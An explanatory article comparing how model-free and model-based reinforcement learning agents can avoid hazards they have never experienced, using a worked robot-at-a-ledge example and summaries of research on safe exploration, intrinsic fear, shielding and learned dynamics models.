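# Avoiding Hazards an Agent Has Never Met: Model-Free and Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Compared

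## What it means to avoid a hazard before meeting it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for the results. Agents trained partly in this way have beaten world champions at Go, and engineers use the method to train robots. The agent normally has to make mistakes to learn, because it finds out that an action is bad by taking it. A mistake in Go can only lose a game, but a robot that falls down a staircase may be damaged beyond repair, so it has to avoid a fall it has never experienced. The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that should learn to avoid accidents without having any.

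A hazard is a state or event that counts as a failure, such as a fall, a collision or a spill. A hazard is unmet if it appears nowhere in the agent's experience or training data. Whether the agent can avoid an unmet hazard depends on what it has learned from other situations, how it stored that knowledge, and what its designers supplied.

### The basic terms

At each step the agent is in some state, which describes its situation, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996), the agent takes action 2 in state 65, receives 7 units of reward and lands in another state. The survey notes that nobody tells the agent which action would have been best in the long run, so the agent has to work that out from the rewards.

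The same action in the same state may lead to different next states. The dynamics, written p(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each next state for each state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A problem with this structure, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, is a Markov decision process.

Reward is immediate, while the value of a state is the total future reward the agent can expect from that state onward. An action in a state has a value in the same sense. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, notes that a state with a low immediate reward can have a high value if it usually leads to good states, and that an effective agent therefore chooses actions by value. The reverse case matters more for hazards, where a state with a high immediate reward can have a low value because it usually leads to a fall.

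Most formulations also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the value is the expected sum of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. Harm shrinks at the same rate. A fall worth −100 that lies 15 steps ahead counts as −86 in the present decision if γ is 0.99, but only −0.003 if γ is 0.5. An agent that discounts so steeply will walk towards a drop for almost any small reward on the way, and may react only when it is too close to stop.

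Designers can express harm as a negative reward or as a separate signal, called the cost, which marks harmful states or events. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposes the separate signal as the standard, with the agent maximising reward subject to limits on cost, because some errors, such as a robot injuring people while it explores, are never acceptable. An agent can make such errors and still earn a good reward score. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a small grid world with a slippery cliff, where the agent must reach a goal without sliding into lava. An agent trained there without a safety mechanism settled at a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety requirement throughout training.

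Agents rarely see the whole state. Under partial observability, an agent receives only an observation, and different states can produce the same one. In Murphy's maze example, one view of a door fits many locations, each of which may require a different action. Some facts never appear in any single observation. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) gives the example of a driving robot whose speed depends on the torque at its wheels, the mass of its load and the friction of the ground. The friction is hidden and changes along the way, so the robot has to infer it from how it has been moving, which requires some memory of past observations and actions.

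### Three ways of learning

An agent can work without a learned model of its environment, and the methods that build one use it in different ways.

A model-free agent stores values or a policy, but nothing that predicts the next state. To act, it uses the stored entry or a trained network's output for its current state.

An agent that plans with a learned model stores an estimate of the dynamics and usually of the reward. When choosing actions, it computes rollouts, the sequences of future states that the model predicts for different sequences of actions, and picks the actions with the best predicted results.

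A recurrent latent world model is a network that compresses past observations into an internal state and predicts how each action changes that state. To choose an action, the agent updates the state, then either follows a policy it trained on rollouts inside the network or runs new rollouts from the current state.

### When failure is final

All of these agents need data, and getting data normally involves exploration, which means taking actions that do not look best on current information in order to learn from them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists "safe exploration" as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. It notes that an exploring agent acts without a good understanding of the consequences. In an Atari game, a bad action loses some score at worst, but outside the game it can destroy the agent or leave it in a state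 it cannot escape. A robot helicopter, for example, can fly into the ground.

The common exploration rules do nothing to prevent this. An ε-greedy agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest. Murphy notes that the rule keeps the agent trying every action in every state, which is useful only where the agent can survive every action. Another rule, R-max, adds a bonus equal to the largest possible reward to any transition the agent does not know well, so the agent rates an untried step over an edge highly. Amodei and colleagues suspect that more sophisticated schemes, which follow one exploratory plan over many steps, could do even more damage, because a coherent bad plan can take the agent further into danger than random actions.

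They then ask whether one should learn about tigers by buying a tiger or by buying a book about tigers. Choosing the book takes very little prior knowledge. Their point is that people can often tell which actions are dangerous before anyone takes them, even with little information about the environment, and that a learning agent ought to be able to do the same. The example does not cover how the agent would get the book or whether it could use it.

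Engineers often write rules for avoiding hazards by hand. A helicopter's software may override the learned policy whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground, and spin the propellers to gain height. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works when few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. They doubt that it extends to an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, where nobody could list the failures beforehand. They also review other remedies, including learning from an expert's demonstrations, exploring in a simulator, staying within a region where even the worst action is recoverable, and asking a person before risky actions. Each has a weakness. For example, simulators miss part of the real world, and a person may face too many questions or have too little time to answer them.

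Theory has mostly avoided the difficulty by assuming that every mistake is reversible. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the strong guarantees for exploration algorithms depend on ergodicity, the assumption that from any state, some policy eventually leads to any other state. Their robot helicopter violates this assumption when it crashes, because it cannot recover on its own. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) discusses a milder condition under which good results still hold, that the agent can leave every state and get back to where the best policy operates. A fatal state violates this condition too. Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, criticize much of the field for studying only ergodic environments. Without ergodicity, unaided learning has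 poor prospects. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, write that in fully general environments, an agent that is sure to learn the best policy eventually must at some point try every finite sequence of actions, including the irrecoverable ones.

Moldovan and Abbeel require that an agent follow an exploratory policy only if, whenever someone calls it back, it could still return home with at least a chosen probability. This requirement replaces the assumption that every mistake is reversible. A novice pilot of a model helicopter takes a similar precaution by flying low enough to land safely if the power is cut. To meet the requirement, the agent must judge actions it has not yet taken, and Moldovan and Abbeel call the ability to learn about them beforehand critical for safety. The agent gains this ability by treating evidence about one state as evidence about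 others.

### Three kinds of unmet hazard

How far evidence can carry depends on what the agent is missing.

In a **new situation**, the agent has data on the mechanics and information about the harm but has never been in the state where the two come together. Suppose a driver has skidded in an empty car park and knows what a fall into a ravine does to a car. Her first icy bend above a ravine is a new situation, but she only has to combine two things she has already learned and has no new physics to discover.

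A **new harm** is an outcome that the agent can predict but does not know to be harmful. A toddler who has knocked over plenty of cups can predict that a vase will fall when pushed, but does not know that anybody will mind. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and that will probably knock over a vase in its path. Better prediction would not save the vase, because the robot's reward does not depend on whether the vase breaks. The designers can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the room may contain many other things that the robot could wreck, and the designers may not think of them all.

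**New mechanics** means that the world behaves in a way the training data do not show. For example, a cook who has put out burning paper with water might throw water on burning oil, making the fire flare up. She knew that fire was bad, and her belief that water puts it out fitted everything she had seen. A cleaning robot whose training data include floors and water but no electricity could likewise put a wet mop in a power socket, another example from Amodei and colleagues. New mechanics are dangerous because the agent may not recognize that its situation is unfamiliar. Machine learning systems can perform badly on inputs unlike their training data while still giving confident outputs.

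These labels describe gaps in the agent's knowledge, so the same drop can be a new situation for one robot and new mechanics for another that has never slipped. A hazard can also involve more than one of these gaps.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk et al., 2021) gives a related classification. "Zero-shot" means that the agent must perform in a new environment without first practising there. The starting states, the dynamics, the reward or the observations may change between training and use. For a self-driving car, Kirk and colleagues give the examples of new locations, road surfaces, journeys, and weather or lighting, respectively. The first three kinds of change correspond roughly to new situations, new mechanics and new harms. The match is not exact, because an agent can also meet a new hazard in an unchanged environment, in a place it never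 visited during training. The fourth kind of change falls outside these categories, since fog, for example, makes an old hazard harder to recognise. Kirk and colleagues also warn that it is easy to construct cases where an agent cannot transfer what it learned without strong knowledge of the new environment. An agent that copes with an unmet hazard is relying on some assumption about how the new case resembles the old ones, whether or not its designers stated that assumption.

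### A robot at a ledge

For example, a robot at the end of a corridor, in front of a ledge, can turn back or step forward. Turning back is worth 0. Stepping forward reaches a coin worth +2, but if the robot slips, it goes over a drop, worth −100. The task ends after either action, so discounting has no effect.

The robot has never been near a drop. In the corridor behind it, however, it has taken 50 steps and slipped in 10 of them, harmlessly each time. The floor at the ledge is the same floor, and the true chance of a slip there is 10/50, or 0.2. The true value of stepping forward is therefore

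0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 100 = 1.6 − 20 = −18.4

and the robot should turn back.

Fifty steps in the corridor give only a rough estimate of the slip rate, with a standard error of nearly 0.06. That is enough, because stepping forward is worthwhile only if the chance of a slip is below 2/102, or about 2 per cent, and the observed rate is ten times that. But the robot also needs a reason to apply the corridor's slip rate to the ledge. If it treats each place separately, it learns nothing about the ledge from the corridor.

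Trying the step risks a fall and is an unreliable way to find out, because four first attempts in five end with a coin. If the task repeated, about a third of such robots (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) would collect five coins in a row, and all their experience would favour stepping forward. A robot that already rates turning back higher can still fall if it keeps exploring. Under the ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1, it steps forward on 5 per cent of its visits to the ledge and falls on 1 per cent of all visits, so a fall is more likely than not over 100 visits.

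The ledge is a new situation if the designers have assigned a value of −100 to a drop and the robot can predict that a slip at the edge ends in one. It is a new harm if the −100 is missing. The robot can still predict that one forward step in five ends at the bottom, but that outcome carries no penalty. The ledge has new mechanics if the −100 is in place but the corridor is carpeted and the ledge is bare. The robot has then taken 50 steps without slipping, and a straightforward estimate from those data gives the forward step a value of +2, while its true value is still −18.4.

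## Learning from rewards alone: model-free methods

When a model-free robot first reaches the ledge, it can use only the values or policy it has learned from rewards elsewhere.

### The Q-learning update

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, is the standard example. The agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, as its current estimate of that action's value. In the simplest version these numbers form a table. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes one entry:

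Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state s′, so γ max Q(s′, a′) is the table's current estimate of the best next action's value, discounted by γ. Adding the reward r gives the target, a new estimate of the original action's value from a single trial. The bracketed term is the difference between the target and the old entry. The learning rate α sets the fraction of that difference the agent closes, from 0, where it learns nothing, to 1, where it discards the old estimate. If s′ ends the task, there is no next action, so the target is just r.

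The dynamics p(s′ | s, a) do not appear in this formula and affect the update only through s′, the state that the environment produced. Over many trials, common outcomes cause more updates than rare ones, so the entry comes to reflect their probabilities, but the agent keeps no record of which outcomes contributed to it. An entry of −18.4 could mean that the action leads to a coin four times in five and a fall otherwise, or that it always loses 18.4. For the same reason, when an outcome becomes better or worse, the entry changes only through new trials.

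The robot slipped in 10 of its 50 steps in the corridor. If a slip there neither reduces the robot's reward nor slows it down, the corridor entries in the table are the same as they would be on a floor where nobody ever slips. The table then doesn't capture the slip rate, which is the one fact the robot needs. Even if the corridor entries did reflect the slip rate, no step in the corridor would change the separate entry for stepping forward at the ledge.

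### Learning about the ledge by falling

Suppose the robot uses a learning rate of 0.5 and starts with every entry at 0. The task ends after either action, so the target is the reward. The first coin, worth +2, raises the value of stepping forward to 0 + 0.5 × (2 − 0) = 1. A second coin raises it to 1.5 and a third to 1.75, while the value of turning back stays at 0. The chance that the first three steps all end in coins is 0.8³, or about 0.51, so about half of such robots would reach their fourth step with an estimate that had only moved in the wrong direction.

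The first fall after those three coins changes the entry to

1.75 + 0.5 × (−100 − 1.75) ≈ −49

and turning back now looks far better. If the fall has destroyed the robot, the correction is useful only to another robot that receives a copy of the table.

The correction may not last, either. If the robot survives and still takes an occasional exploratory step, each coin it finds moves the entry halfway to +2. Five coins in a row, which happens about a third of the time, would raise the entry from −49 to about 0.4, above the value of turning back. A learning rate of 0.5 gives recent trials most of the weight. If the robot averaged all its trials equally, the entry would settle near the true −18.4, but only after many falls. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning finds the best policy in any finite Markov decision process, provided that the learning rate shrinks in a suitable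 way and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. To meet the second condition, the robot has to keep stepping forward at the ledge.

An agent needs more failures to learn about a delayed hazard. Suppose the robot begins to slide five steps before it goes over the edge and cannot stop. The first fall changes only the entry for the last of those steps. Each later fall can carry the loss back one more step, so the entry for the decision that started the slide changes on the fifth fall at the earliest. An agent that stores and replays its experience can learn more from each fall, but it must still fall at least once.

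### Policy gradients

A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy itself. The policy is usually a neural network with parameters θ, which outputs a probability π(a | s) for each action a in state s. The agent acts for a while, adds up its rewards, and changes θ to make actions followed by high totals more likely and those followed by low totals less likely.

The dynamics drop out of the calculation at an identifiable point. The probability of a whole sequence of states and actions is a product of two kinds of factor, the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the next states. To find out how to change θ, the algorithm differentiates the logarithm of this product. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and since θ has no effect on the environment, the terms for the dynamics vanish:

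∇ log (probability of the sequence) = Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The agent can thus improve its policy without knowing the dynamics, as long as it keeps getting sequences from the environment to learn from. At the ledge, the result looks much like that of Q-learning. For example, a policy with a single parameter θ might step forward with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), initially 0.5. With a step size of 0.5, collecting three coins raises this probability to 0.62, then 0.71, then 0.76, and one fall then cuts it to about 1 in 40,000.

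Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, is a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Several of the experiments below use it.

### Forgetting a hazard

A table is useless in a large problem because the agent rarely visits the same state twice. A deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network that takes in a state and outputs a value for each action. The agent stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains the network on random samples from it. The network uses the same parameters for every state, so training on one state also changes the values of others.

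This sharing creates a problem that Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) try to fix in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. An agent that has learned to avoid a hazard stops visiting it. The states around the hazard then make up less and less of the training data, and training on everything else can overwrite what the network had learned about them. The agent then returns to the hazard, fails and has to learn to avoid it again. A bigger penalty does not help, because the replay buffer eventually discards the penalized failures. Keeping all past experience does not help either, because the failures still become a negligible fraction of the data.

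To show this in isolation, Lipton and colleagues built Adventure Seeker, a game with a simple exact solution. A player stands on a hill, at a position between 0 and 1, and each turn moves 0.01 to the left or right, with random noise of about the same size. The reward equals the position, so it is greater higher up the hill, but a player who goes beyond 1 falls off. The best policy is to go right below some threshold and left above it. A DQN quickly learned a good policy, but as training continued, it began going right from every position. In Cart-Pole, a classic task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the DQN eventually kept failing at a constant rate.

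Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that serves as a danger classifier. After each failure, the agent puts the last k states before it into a buffer of dangerous states, and puts the earlier states of that episode into a buffer of safe ones. It trains the classifier on batches drawn half from each buffer, so the dangerous states keep their share of the data however rare they become. The classifier's output F(s) is an estimate of the probability that state s leads to a failure within k steps, and the agent subtracts it from the Q-learning target:

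target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here λ sets the size of the penalty, which applies as soon as the agent enters a dangerous state. This may be several steps before anything goes wrong, so the loss does not have to propagate back through the values one step at a time.

On Adventure Seeker, with k = 5 and λ = 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Cart-Pole needed k = 20. With k = 5, some agents kept failing, because it is already too late to save the pole five moves before it drops. Lipton and colleagues also tried training the DQN more often on its past failures, a more obvious fix, but found no improvement.

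They then tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a failure. In Asteroids, the agents with intrinsic fear scored higher than plain DQNs and lost fewer lives. The difference was largest in Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a busy road. The plain DQN never scored within the time allowed, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross. In Seaquest, the score went up, but the agent lost lives about as often as before, perhaps because it had found a way to trade lives for points.

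The penalty might also discourage useful actions. Lipton and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, an agent with an accurate classifier loses at most λε in average reward if the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005. The bound is weak when good play requires going near the danger, as it may in Seaquest.

Intrinsic fear cannot help an agent avoid its first failure, because the classifier learns from a buffer of dangerous states that is empty until the agent has failed once. But to use the method, designers need only be able to recognise a failure after it has happened.

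### Limits on cost

Intrinsic fear mixes the hazard into the value that the agent maximises. Constrained methods use the separate cost signal that Ray and colleagues proposed, with a limit d on its expected total. PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO, enforces the limit by maximising

expected reward − w × (expected cost − d)

and adjusting the weight w during training. The weight rises while the measured cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. The designers therefore choose how many failures they will tolerate and do not have to guess how many points each one should cost.

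Because the limit applies to an average, the agent can satisfy it and still fall. Suppose the designers of the ledge robot remove the −100 from the reward and instead set a limit of 0.05 falls per visit. Stepping forward now earns 1.6 on average and causes a fall 20% of the time. The best policy within the limit steps forward on a quarter of visits, so the robot falls on one visit in twenty, exactly the limit. A limit of zero would forbid this, but the agent can measure its rate of falling only by falling. Before the first fall the measured rate is zero, so the constraint seems to hold and the weight w has no effect.

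Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, argue that under a constraint of this kind, an agent either repeats its mistakes or faces a limit so strict that it avoids them but earns very little reward, for example by standing still. Their alternative, ShieldPPO, stores every catastrophic state-action pair in a table and never allows the agent to repeat it.

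They compared ShieldPPO with PPO-Lagrangian and other methods on a grid where reaching the goal earned 10 and stepping into lava earned −1000. About 94 per cent of episodes contained no lava. Only ShieldPPO reliably reached the best policy. It never repeated a mistake, while every other method repeated at least one within the first 200 episodes. PPO-Lagrangian, which limits average harm, ended up with a negative return. Another method, which limits the risk of very bad outcomes, learned to hardly move.

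In another experiment, ten agents shared one table and reached the best policy about ten times faster than agents with separate tables. One agent's fall thus protected nine others that had never met the hazard. This works only if somebody can tell the agents which action was the mistake, which Shperberg and colleagues assume. When the failure is a long slide or a skid, identifying that action may be the hardest part.

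The table covers only the exact state and action that went wrong. This weakness did not show in the test grid because its designers made generalisation impossible by hiding the lava from the agents and giving them only a code for each arrangement. Shperberg and colleagues point out that a trained classifier could replace the table and recognise mistakes that no agent had yet made. It would also block some safe actions and allow some past mistakes to be repeated.

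### Known lava in new places

A model-free agent that stores its values in a table treats each state separately, so it cannot avoid a hazard it has not met. An agent that uses a neural network may avoid some such hazards, because the network tends to give similar values to similar inputs and so has values of some kind for states the agent has never visited.

Those values may be bad. DeepMind (2017) described an agent that learned to avoid lava in one small gridworld but ran straight into the lava when the researchers moved it. The agent had trained on a single layout, where following a fixed route works as well as understanding lava.

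Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much training on more layouts helps. Each level was a 5 by 5 grid with some walls, one lava square (reward −1) and one goal square (reward +1). In the harder version, the agent saw only the 3 by 3 area around it and revealed the rest by moving. They trained DQNs on between 1 and 1,000 levels for a million episodes, then tested them on unseen levels with no further learning. They counted running out of the 50 allowed moves as an acceptable failure and stepping into the lava as an unacceptable one.

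Even agents trained on 1,000 levels, which they played almost perfectly, stepped into lava on some new levels. The failure rates were fairly low, and the highest value marked on the chart for the harder version is 9 per cent. But the agents had met lava repeatedly in training, and the new levels had the same rules. In earlier gridworld experiments by Zhang and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues cite, agents needed about 10,000 training levels to generalise perfectly.

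Two simple additions reduced the failures without eliminating them. The first was to train nine networks from different starting points and act on the average of their outputs, so that one network's overestimate of a lava square carried only a ninth of the weight. The second was a blocker, a classifier trained on state-action pairs collected during training, each labeled by whether it had ended in lava. At test time, if the blocker estimated that an action's chance of disaster was above a threshold, the agent moved on to its next-best action. With more than 100 training levels, agents with the blocker solved fewer levels than plain DQNs did, probably because it also stopped many harmless moves.

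The blocker works only on the step immediately before the lava. That is too late in CoinRun, a game that the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group describes in a post about later experiments (OATML, 2019). The agent runs and jumps through a level towards a coin. It can land in lava about five steps after jumping and cannot change course in mid-air, so the fatal decision comes well before the failure.

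Averaging over an ensemble of five PPO agents did not significantly reduce failures in CoinRun. The researchers suspect that averaging made the behaviour less coherent from one step to the next, which hardly matters in a gridworld but can ruin a jump. The spread of the five agents' value estimates did help to predict a failure one step ahead, when a person might be asked to step in, though a warning that late is of little use if the agent is already in mid-air. In tests on 1,000 new levels, the spread helped most when the agents had trained on only 10 levels. It helped less after training on 200 levels, or when the task was to predict a failure within ten steps.

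All of these hazards are new situations in the sense of the previous section, because only the arrangement changed between training and testing. The lava, its penalty and the rules of movement stayed the same. The agents could also learn about lava in a simulator, where falling into it did no lasting damage. The experiments are evidence that networks can apply what they learned about a hazard in a new place, though they make errors. The experiments did not test a harm or a mechanism that was missing from training.

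Similarity can also mislead. The states in the robot's experience that most resemble the ledge are corridor states, where stepping forward never did any harm. A network trained on those would probably treat the step at the ledge as harmless too, and rate it even more highly if the robot had picked up coins before. To generalise correctly, it would need experience of falls at other ledges.

### Planning without an explicit model

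A network could also learn during training to work out where its actions lead. This would be better than matching similar cases, because the network might then recognise a dangerous route in a place it had never been. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, report the first evidence from inside a model-free agent that such learning can happen.

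Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agent is a recurrent network that runs three rounds of computation before each move. Its training covered 250 million moves and did not include predicting next states.

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict from the network's internal activations the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did much better than probes that received only the board, so much of the answer came from the network's own computation. Across the whole board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the routes at first followed an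 obvious but blocked path, then switched to a longer one. The routes also improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation.

The probes alone could not show that the agent used these routes, so the researchers altered the activations to favour a different route and watched what the agent did. In levels where it would normally take a short path, they pushed its internal plan towards a longer one. When they altered the last of the network's three layers, the agent took the long path in 98.8 per cent of cases, against 27.8 per cent after random changes of similar size. For routes along which the agent pushed a box, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent. Altering the earlier layers changed the box routes less often, in 56.2 and 72.7 per cent of cases, but still much more often than random changes did.

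This is good evidence that an agent can consider consequences without an explicit model. "Model-free" describes how the designers trained the agent, and the network may learn abilities they did not design it to have. The agent also formed plans in levels unlike those it trained on, including some with extra boxes and some with walls that appeared and disappeared.

The Sokoban result is weaker evidence about hazards. Sokoban has no chance events and no hidden information, and a push works the same way in every level. The agent could ruin any number of levels while it learned the rules. Its planning may well help with a new situation, such as a dead end in an unfamiliar level, but the agent has no obvious way to know about a floor that behaves differently. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simple version of PacMan and in a different kind of network. They leave open whether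 a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### What a capable agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals in an environment must have learned that environment's dynamics, whether or not its designers gave it a model. One can recover an approximate copy of the transition probabilities by observing which actions the agent picks for different goals.

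The corridor example shows how the recovery method works. Suppose an observer asks the robot to take 100 steps, aim for either at most k slips or more than k, and announce its choice with its first move. A competent robot chooses whichever result is more likely. When k is 5, it should bet on more than 5 slips, and when k is 40, on at most 40. Its choice switches when k is about 20, so the observer can conclude that the slip rate is about 20 in 100 without seeing the floor.

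The theorem has demanding assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, its dynamics never change, and the agent can see the whole state. Every state must be reachable from every other. The agent takes a goal as an input and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. For every goal with up to n stages, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the recovered one, then

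|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or handles longer goals. Richens and colleagues prove separately that if the agent can handle only single-stage goals that it must achieve immediately, we can learn nothing useful about the probabilities from its choices.

The bound is informative for common events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, a slip rate of 20 per cent is recovered to within 6 percentage points. It is less useful for rare events. At a slip rate of 2 per cent, roughly the point where stepping forward at the ledge stops being worthwhile, the same agent's error can be as large as 2.1 percentage points, so a recovered model with no slips would still satisfy the theorem. Many serious hazards are low-probability transitions, and Richens and colleagues note that an agent that is imperfect, or that handles only goals of limited length,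 need not have learned every such transition.

The theorem also assumes an agent that is already competent and does not cover how it became so. A robot that had reached this standard throughout a building, including the ledge, would have learned the ledge's slip rate, possibly by falling. The theorem guarantees nothing about the ledge for a robot that is competent only in the corridor. The recovered model contains the probabilities of moving between states but does not identify which states are harmful, so it would not help with a new harm.

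*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions, extending the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and agents that do not see the whole state. It also requires success at a smaller set of goals. Agents that randomise must be more reliable, with δ below one half, and their choices give a less accurate model. The proof still assumes that every state is reachable from every other, because the agent has to come back and try the same action many times. Neither version of the theorem therefore applies where the agent cannot recover from a fall.

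## Planning with a learned model

A dynamics model is trained to predict where each step leads, so it learns how often the agent slips in the corridor, even if slipping there is harmless. A Q-learning table does not retain this rate, because a harmless slip does not change the reward. An agent that plans with the model may be able to use the slip rate to estimate the risk of falling at the ledge before it takes a step there.

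### From data to action

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, describe an algorithm called PETS, short for probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling. It follows a procedure that many model-based methods share:

1. **Collect.** The agent acts at random for one trial and stores every transition, meaning the state, the action and the next state.
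2. **Fit.** It trains a neural network to predict the next state from the state and action. The network outputs a mean and a variance, and training raises the probability it gives to the next states that really occurred.
3. **Predict.** From its current state, the agent runs many candidate action sequences through the model. Each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction.
4. **Score.** It adds up the rewards along each predicted path.
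5. **Act.** It takes only the first action of the best sequence, observes the real next state and plans again from there.
6. **Refit.** After the trial, it adds the new transitions to its data and trains the model again.

In model-predictive control, an agent plans ahead, takes one action, and then replans from the state it actually reaches. Errors in the last prediction therefore do not carry over into the next plan.

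PETS trains an ensemble of five networks, each on a different random resample of the data. To score an action sequence, it simulates 20 copies of the robot, called particles, and averages their rewards. The copies follow different networks and different random draws, so they spread out where the outcome is uncertain. The planner samples new sequences near those that have scored well so far.

On four simulated control tasks, PETS reached the final performance of PPO in fewer than 100 trials. On the task where a two-legged robot learns to run, it needed 125 times less data than PPO and 8 times less than Soft Actor-Critic, both model-free methods. An agent can fail at any real step, so one that learns from fewer steps will tend to have fewer accidents, even if its planner ignores hazards.

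### Searching and practising

PETS uses its model to search for an action at every step. An agent can also use a model to generate training data for a policy. Richard Sutton proposed this in 1990 with an algorithm called Dyna, which repeatedly learns a model, generates transitions from it and trains a policy on them. The training step can be an ordinary model-free update such as Q-learning, applied to both real and generated transitions.

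*When to Trust Your Model* (Michael Janner and colleagues, 2019) introduced Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), a modern version of this approach. MBPO uses an ensemble of networks to run short rollouts from real states in the agent's past, then trains the policy on the results. Janner reports in *Model-based reinforcement learning* (2020) that MBPO matched the final performance of the best model-free algorithms, often with a tenth of the data.

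Planning requires a search at every step, and a fast-moving robot may not have time for it. A simple planner also ignores everything beyond the end of its rollouts. A trained policy acts quickly, and the value estimates used to train it can reflect events further ahead than any one rollout, but it needs more training before new information changes its behavior. If the designers raise the penalty for a fall, a planner uses the new penalty in its next plan, while an MBPO agent has to retrain first.

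### Two models of the ledge

Suppose the robot's model predicts how far a step will carry it, given the type of floor. The floor at the ledge is the same as in the corridor, so the model applies the corridor's slip rate of 0.2 and predicts that one forward step in five will end beyond the edge. The designers have set the reward for a drop at −100, so the planner scores the forward step at its true value, −18.4, and turning back at 0. The robot turns back on its first visit, without needing any falls to learn from. A Dyna robot with this model would reach the same decision by falling repeatedly in simulation. Its Q-learning update, which needed real falls when the robot had no model, would use the simulated falls to lower the entry for stepping forward.

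Stepping forward is worthwhile only if the slip rate is below about 2 per cent, so one slip in 50 steps would be just enough to turn the robot back. The chance that a robot would see no slips in 50 steps, and so step forward, is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. After five steps in the corridor, though, a third of robots would have seen no slips, and their models would predict +2.

The robot could instead use a dynamics model that is a table counting where each action led from each cell of the floor. The table can be perfectly accurate for the corridor, but it has no counts for the ledge cell, so the estimated chance of a slip there is 0/0, which is undefined. The designers must therefore choose a default for untried cells. With an optimistic default, as in R-max, the robot steps onto the ledge. A pessimistic default keeps it off the ledge but also keeps it out of every other cell it has not tried,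 including most of the corridor on its first day.

Both robots have a model and a known penalty for falling. The first avoids the fall because its model generalises from one place to another, while the second has no basis for avoiding it. A model-free network also generalises, but it transfers the value of stepping forward from the corridor to the ledge, and that value is very different in the two places, whereas the slip rate is the same. A model therefore helps in a new situation when the dynamics stay the same from place to place and only their consequences differ.

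Learned models generalise to some extent. Janner describes an experiment that trained models on data from one policy and tested them on states that later policies visited. More training data reduced the error on the later policies' states as well as on the original ones. This result is encouraging for states fairly close to the data, which an improving policy usually visits next. It is much weaker evidence about a different kind of floor. The robot that trained on carpet also has a model that generalises, but it goes over the edge when it plans with that model.

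### Making a predicted failure costly enough

Once a model can predict failures, the penalty for them must be large enough to outweigh any reward the agent could collect on the way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2021) derives how large the penalty must be. In its method, the designer supplies a test that recognises failed states, such as a robot having fallen over or a car being on the wrong side of the road. An agent with a model can apply this test to states it has predicted but not reached, whereas a model-free agent can apply it only to states it has reached.

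Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a failure but the agent can no longer avoid one. Their example is a car so close to a pedestrian, and moving so fast, that braking will not stop it in time. The designer would have to know the dynamics to list these states, so Thomas and colleagues instead assume that every irrecoverable state leads to a failure within a fixed number of steps, H, whatever the agent does. For the car, H is at most the number of steps it takes to brake to a halt.

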